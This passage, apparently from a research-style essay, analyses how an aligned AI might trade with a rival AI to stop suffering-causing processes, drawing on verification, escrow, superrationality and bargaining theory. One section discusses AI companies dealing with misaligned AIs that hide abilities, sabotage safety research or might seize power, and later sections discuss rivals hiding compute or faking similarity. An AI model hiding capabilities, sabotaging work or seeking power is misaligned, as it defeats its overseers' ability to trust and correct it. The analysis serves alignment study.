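The aligned AI could also trade for a limit on something visible, such as the number of stars the rival uses. The rival might respond by packing more suffering into each star, but a reliable partial reduction can still be worth as much as an unreliable promise to stop completely. A cap that is certain to cut suffering by 40 percent is worth 4 units to the aligned AI, the same as a promise to stop completely with a q of 0.4. Adverse selection is also less of a problem, because a dishonest rival gains nothing by agreeing to a cap that it can't secretly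 exceed.

The aligned AI could also trade only in places it can observe. Suppose 30 of the rival's 100 processes run in such places, and the aligned AI pays 5 units per period for each one that stops running there. The rival might collect the payment by moving a process elsewhere instead of shutting it down. If moving a process loses the rival 1 unit per period and shutting it down loses 2, the rival gains 4 by moving it and 3 by shutting it down. It will shut the process down only if moving it would lose more than 2. Such a deal is therefore most promising for processes that have to run in a particular place, perhaps because they control nearby machines and signals from further away would arrive too late.

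### Paying after the results are in

Redwood Research suggests keeping most of an AI's reward in escrow until society is stable and has better tools for judging whether the AI kept its word. Those tools might include more capable AIs that humans can trust, and methods for reading the first AI's motives directly.

A patient rival can easily wait for payment. Suppose confirmation takes 100 periods. If the rival's δ is 0.99, a unit paid then is worth about 0.37 units now, so an honest rival needs 5.5 units instead of 2. An aligned AI with the same δ values those 5.5 future units at 2 units today, so it is no worse off. But a rival with a δ of 0.95 would need about 338 units, which the aligned AI would value at 124 today.

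The delay also moves some of the doubt to the rival, which has to trust that the aligned AI will still exist and be willing to compensate it. The evidence has to last too. The aligned AI should compensate the rival only if it finds good evidence of compliance, because if it does so whenever it finds no signs of cheating, the rival can cheat and destroy the records.

### Removing the reason to cheat

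The rival gains 2 units by cheating because the painless substitute is 2 units worse for it. If the aligned AI invents a substitute that is only 0.5 units worse, a deal is possible even if q is as low as 0.05. If it invents one that works better than the original, a rival that is indifferent to suffering will adopt it without payment or monitoring.

The rival would want to check the software for sabotage, but it would do so on its own machines, which is much easier than searching someone else's territory. This approach offers nothing to a rival that values suffering for its own sake, and there may be tasks for which no painless method is as good.

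### What a buyer can confirm at once

AI companies would face similar problems if they tried to make deals with misaligned AIs. Such a deal can fail because there is too little to gain, because the AI doubts that the company will pay, or because the company doubts that the AI will do its part. The gains and each side's trust roughly multiply, like q and r, so a generous offer can make up for some distrust but not for a complete lack of trust. How much the company has to trust the AI depends on what the company is buying.

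| What the AI could sell | When the company could check it |
|---|---|
| Evidence of its own misalignment, such as a demonstration of an ability it had hidden | Usually at once |
| Honest work, such as safety research it would otherwise have sabotaged | At once for some tasks, perhaps years later for others |
| A promise not to seize power | Usually only later |

A company with little trust in its AI should start by buying evidence of misalignment, since it can pay on delivery. It could also buy a short period of honest work and use the results to train a replacement, so it wouldn't have to rely on the first AI for long.

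A promise to stop a hidden process is hard to verify, much like a promise not to seize power. But the rival could also sell information that the aligned AI can check at once, such as the location of an undeclared site. The aligned AI could visit the site and complete the trade if it found the process there. This wouldn't show that there were no other sites, and the rival might build new ones in order to sell their locations. Buying the methods the rival uses to hide its computers would be more useful, because the aligned AI could test them on a known site and then search more effectively elsewhere.

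The rival might worry that admitting to a hidden site would weaken its position in later negotiations. Redwood Research, following the political scientist Robert Powell, points out that this is partly a commitment problem. The rival could safely reveal its secrets if the aligned AI could bind itself not to exploit them.

Redwood Research is considering AIs that have little chance of taking over by themselves, so even a modest offer may be their best option. If an AI is more powerful and always wants more resources, Redwood expects it to ignore the offer and try to take over. A superintelligent rival is much closer to this second kind of AI.

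### Cooperating without any observation

Suppose the aligned AI will never learn whether the rival stopped. Some decision theorists think the two might still have reason to cooperate, because each agent's choice is evidence about the other's.

Douglas Hofstadter made this argument in 1983 and called it superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a version in which 20 people each receive a letter asking them to answer C or D without talking to one another. Anyone who answers C earns $2 for each of the other 19 people, and anyone who answers D gets $5. Each person is $5 better off answering D, whatever the others do. But everyone gets $38 if they all answer C, and only $5 if they all answer D.

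The letter also says that the organiser chose the participants because they think alike about problems of this kind. If so, someone who reasons their way to C should expect most of the others to reach C too. Hofstadter compares this to long division. Pupils don't choose the answer to 507 divided by 13, and all who work it out correctly get the same one.

The participants don't have to think exactly alike. If answering C raises by p the probability that each of the other 19 answers C, it brings in an extra 19 × $2 × p on average, which is more than $5 if p is above about 13 percent.

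In the moral trade, the rival gives up 2 units by stopping and gains 5 if the aligned AI pays. It should stop if it estimates that stopping adds at least 0.4 to the probability of payment. The aligned AI gives up 5 units by paying and gains 10 if the rival stops. It should pay if paying adds at least 0.5 to the probability that the rival stops.

Changing the price can shift this burden from one agent to the other. At a price of P, the rival needs an increase of 2/P and the aligned AI needs an increase of P/10. The product of these increases is always 0.2, the same threshold as for q and r. If both agents think the connection between their choices is equally strong, the trade is easiest at a price of about 4.5, where each needs an increase of about 0.45.

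Neither agent has to check on the other. *Invitation to comment on a draft*, a post that introduced Oesterheld's paper, compares this to a prisoner's dilemma against one's own copy. Knowing beforehand that the copy reasons the same way is enough.

An agent can't use this reasoning to get everyone else to cooperate while it cheats. Oesterheld imagines a participant called Dennis who decides that the rational rule is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. The others have no reason to care about Dennis's name, and if they reason as he does, they will make exceptions for themselves. Similarly, a rival that plans to carry on at the last moment should expect an aligned AI that reasons the same way to withhold payment then too.

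### When information gets in the way

Oesterheld also describes a variant in which a postal worker tells a participant handing in a card marked C that 18 of the other 19 will answer D, and that these predictions are almost always right. The participant's own answer is now hardly any evidence about what the others will do, so D looks better. If everyone hears a prediction like this, nearly everyone answers D, and they all end up poorer than if they had heard nothing.

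This could easily happen in the moral trade, because the rival can count the units it receives. Once 5 units have arrived, stopping no longer makes the payment more likely, and the rival gains 2 by carrying on. The two agents should therefore decide at the same time, before either can see what the other has done. If they are 900 light-years apart, they have 900 years to do this, so the distance that slows inspection helps them here.

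The rival could also decide on a policy before any payment arrives and stick to it afterwards. Agents that follow certain decision theories would do this, because they always do what they would have committed to before getting the latest news. But the aligned AI would have to know that the rival reasoned this way.

### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists reject the whole argument. They hold that an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and stopping the process doesn't cause a distant agent to reciprocate. Whatever the aligned AI does, the rival is 2 units better off continuing the process.

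The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a small sum. A very reliable predictor has already put a larger sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Taking both boxes can't change what is in the closed box, but people who take only the closed box usually end up richer. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent favoured taking both boxes and about 20 percent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

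The reply to the causal argument is strong for exact copies. Two deterministic copies in the same situation can't choose differently, so they either both cooperate or both cheat. The aligned AI and the rival aren't copies, so all four outcomes remain possible, including the two where only one of them cheats.

Even a causal decision theorist would sometimes arrange to cooperate. If it knew that someone was going to copy it tonight and make the copies play Hofstadter's game, it would train itself today to answer C, because this would cause the copies to answer C. But this only works before the copying. If the rival already exists and will never examine the aligned AI, the aligned AI cannot affect the rival's choice by changing itself.

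Another objection is that treating choices as evidence leads to absurd behaviour. In one example, a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people want to chew gum. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of those who chew gum die, compared with 99 percent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Gum lowers the death rate in both groups, but people who chew it die far more often overall because most of them have the gene. Avoiding gum because chewing it is evidence of having the gene would therefore be a mistake. Oesterheld replies that this correlation comes from a gene that influences people's choices, whereas two similar reasoners reach the same answer because they are working through the same problem. Several decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with similar agents. He also argues that someone who decides by studying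 the statistics, instead of following a craving, may learn nothing about their genes from the choice.

The disagreement is a practical problem for the aligned AI even if it is sure that the causal view is wrong. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011; "anthropic" refers to reasoning about one's own existence, not to the AI company) points out that cooperating with a causal decision theorist would be foolish, because they wouldn't cooperate in return. The aligned AI therefore needs evidence of how its rival makes decisions, and it may have no way to get any.

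Today's AI models differ on this. In the experiments by Kundu and colleagues, most models cooperated at high similarity, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini never did, even at 100 percent, and it tended to reason as if the other player's choice were independent of its own. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to be more favourable to evidential decision theory, which counts a choice as evidence. This is a modest reason to think superintelligences might accept the argument, though the trend could reflect how companies train their models more than which theory is right.

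### Are the two agents similar enough?

The aligned AI and the rival have different goals and probably different designs, and they are deciding about different things. Oesterheld thinks different goals are no obstacle, because agents with very different values can use the same decision theory. Only their reasoning about whether to cooperate has to be similar. But a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 is a lot to expect from two agents that have little else in common. Oesterheld himself doubts that the conditions for superrationality usually hold on Earth.

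His own argument relies on large numbers instead. A vast or infinite universe may contain an enormous number of agents facing similar choices, and even a weak correlation with each of them adds up. If cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1 percent more likely to cooperate, the expected number of cooperators rises by 10 million. In the moral trade, if paying makes each of many rivals 1 percent more likely to stop, the aligned AI needs only 50 of them to justify spending 5 units. The rival needs 40 aligned AIs that are each 1 percent more likely to pay. But this requires both agents to care about what happens in places they will never see, and the rival may want only the resources it can use itself.

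Gains from trade shrink quickly when agents are uncertain about who else exists. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which the value of resources rises with their square root. In this example, the gains fall roughly with the square of each kind of agent's confidence that the other kind exists, so halving that confidence leaves about a quarter of the gains. The gains fall more slowly if the value of extra resources drops off faster.

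Agents that can't communicate also have to settle on the same terms independently. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains. In the numerical example, those gains are 10 − P and P − 2, and their product is largest at a price of 6. At that price, the rival would need its choice to raise the probability of payment by 1/3, while the aligned AI would need an increase of 0.6.

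The agents would need much less luck if they could get one trustworthy number showing how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two players each submit a program that cooperates if the measured difference between the programs is below some threshold. The measurement includes a random error between 0 and 1. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains a player 1 unit and reduces the other's payoff by 3. If both set a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. A player that lowers its threshold to 0.9 cheats 20 percent of the time and gains 0.2 units, but the change also makes the other player cheat 10 percent of the time, so it loses 0.3. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because changing the program changes the measurement. With a suitable measure, one number can support every cooperative outcome that reading the full code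 can.

The difficulty is finding a measure of similarity that a rival can't distort. Kundu and colleagues compared five language models on four benchmarks. One method scored similarity by how often the models' answers agreed. The models mostly cooperated when given their scores from a test of moral reasoning, but their scores from a very hard exam were so low that they almost always cheated each other. When the models instead judged similarity from each other's answers and explanations, they gave high scores even on that exam. A dishonest rival could write its explanations to sound like the aligned AI's.

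### Several buyers

Many agents may also want the process to stop. Each would prefer that the others give up resources to stop it, since the suffering ends whoever does. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy and value private projects a thousand times as much as some good they all share. If everyone switched to the shared good, each would get a million galaxies' worth of it and be a thousand times better off. But each would do better still by continuing to use their own galaxy for private projects while the others switched.

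Forethought expected advanced AI to solve this free-rider problem through voluntary contracts, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. For example, someone might change their own values so that they no longer cared about the shared good and could refuse to contribute. Correlated reasoning removes the temptation to hold back, because an agent that holds back should expect similar agents to do the same. It could therefore help the buyers share the price, even if it doesn't help them trust the rival.

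### No deal, or separation

If the aligned AI can't find a deal worth making, it keeps its 5 units per period and the process continues. It could spend those units on reducing suffering in its own territory or developing better painless methods. Without a deal, the stronger agent won't necessarily destroy the weaker one, since it may gain more by taxing it, as Thompson argues.

The agents could also agree on a border and leave each other alone. A fleet crossing a border is easier to see than what a computer is running, so this agreement needs much less verification. It protects each agent's own projects but does nothing for the minds on the rival's side. It also has to survive changes in the balance of power.

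This is one of the commitment problems in Fearon's account of war. Suppose each agent has resources worth 1,000 units, and a war would destroy 200 of the combined 2,000 and give the winner the rest. With even odds, war has an expected value of 900 to each agent, so both prefer peace even before counting the suffering. But suppose the aligned AI expects the rival's chance of winning to rise to 80 percent. War would then be worth only 360 to the aligned AI, and the rival could demand nearly everything it has beyond 360 units. The rival might sincerely promise not to use its future strength, but if it can't bind itself, the aligned AI does better to fight now for an expected 900.

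Redwood Research also discusses Fearon's third explanation for war, that the two sides may want something they can't divide, as some people have said of Jerusalem. It agrees with Fearon that such cases are rare. Suffering is usually easy to divide, since the agents can bargain over one process at a time, but an agent that refused on principle to tolerate any suffering might reject every partial deal.

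### When peace cannot deliver what victory can

The aligned AI's concern about suffering can make war more attractive to it. With a δ of 0.99, ending the process forever is worth 1,000 units to it. If it wins a war, it gets the remaining 1,800 units of resources and ends the process, for a total of 2,800. If it loses, it gets nothing and the process continues. At even odds, war is therefore worth 1,400 to it, compared with 1,000 for peace without a deal.

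A verified trade would prevent this war because it is worth 5 units per period to the aligned AI, or 500 in total, which makes peace worth 1,500. An unverified trade might still lead to war. If q is 0.6 and the price is 5, for example, the aligned AI gains only 1 unit per period, so peace is worth 1,100 and it prefers to fight. Without any trade, the rival would have to hand over at least 400 units to prevent war. That would leave the rival with 600, and it expects 900 from war, so it would also prefer to fight.

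Fearon expects some settlement to be better than war for both sides, but in this example that is true only if the settlement includes a trade they can verify. The two agents' expected payoffs add up to 2,800 with a verified trade, 2,300 with war, and 2,000 with peace and no trade. If the aligned AI won the war, it could search every computer it captured, which would give it the assurance that the rival's promise could not.

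The case for war depends heavily on what would happen if the aligned AI lost. If a victorious rival used the captured resources to double the process, the aligned AI would value defeat at −1,000. War would then be worth 900 to it, less than the 1,000 it has without a deal. Any suffering the war caused would lower that figure further.
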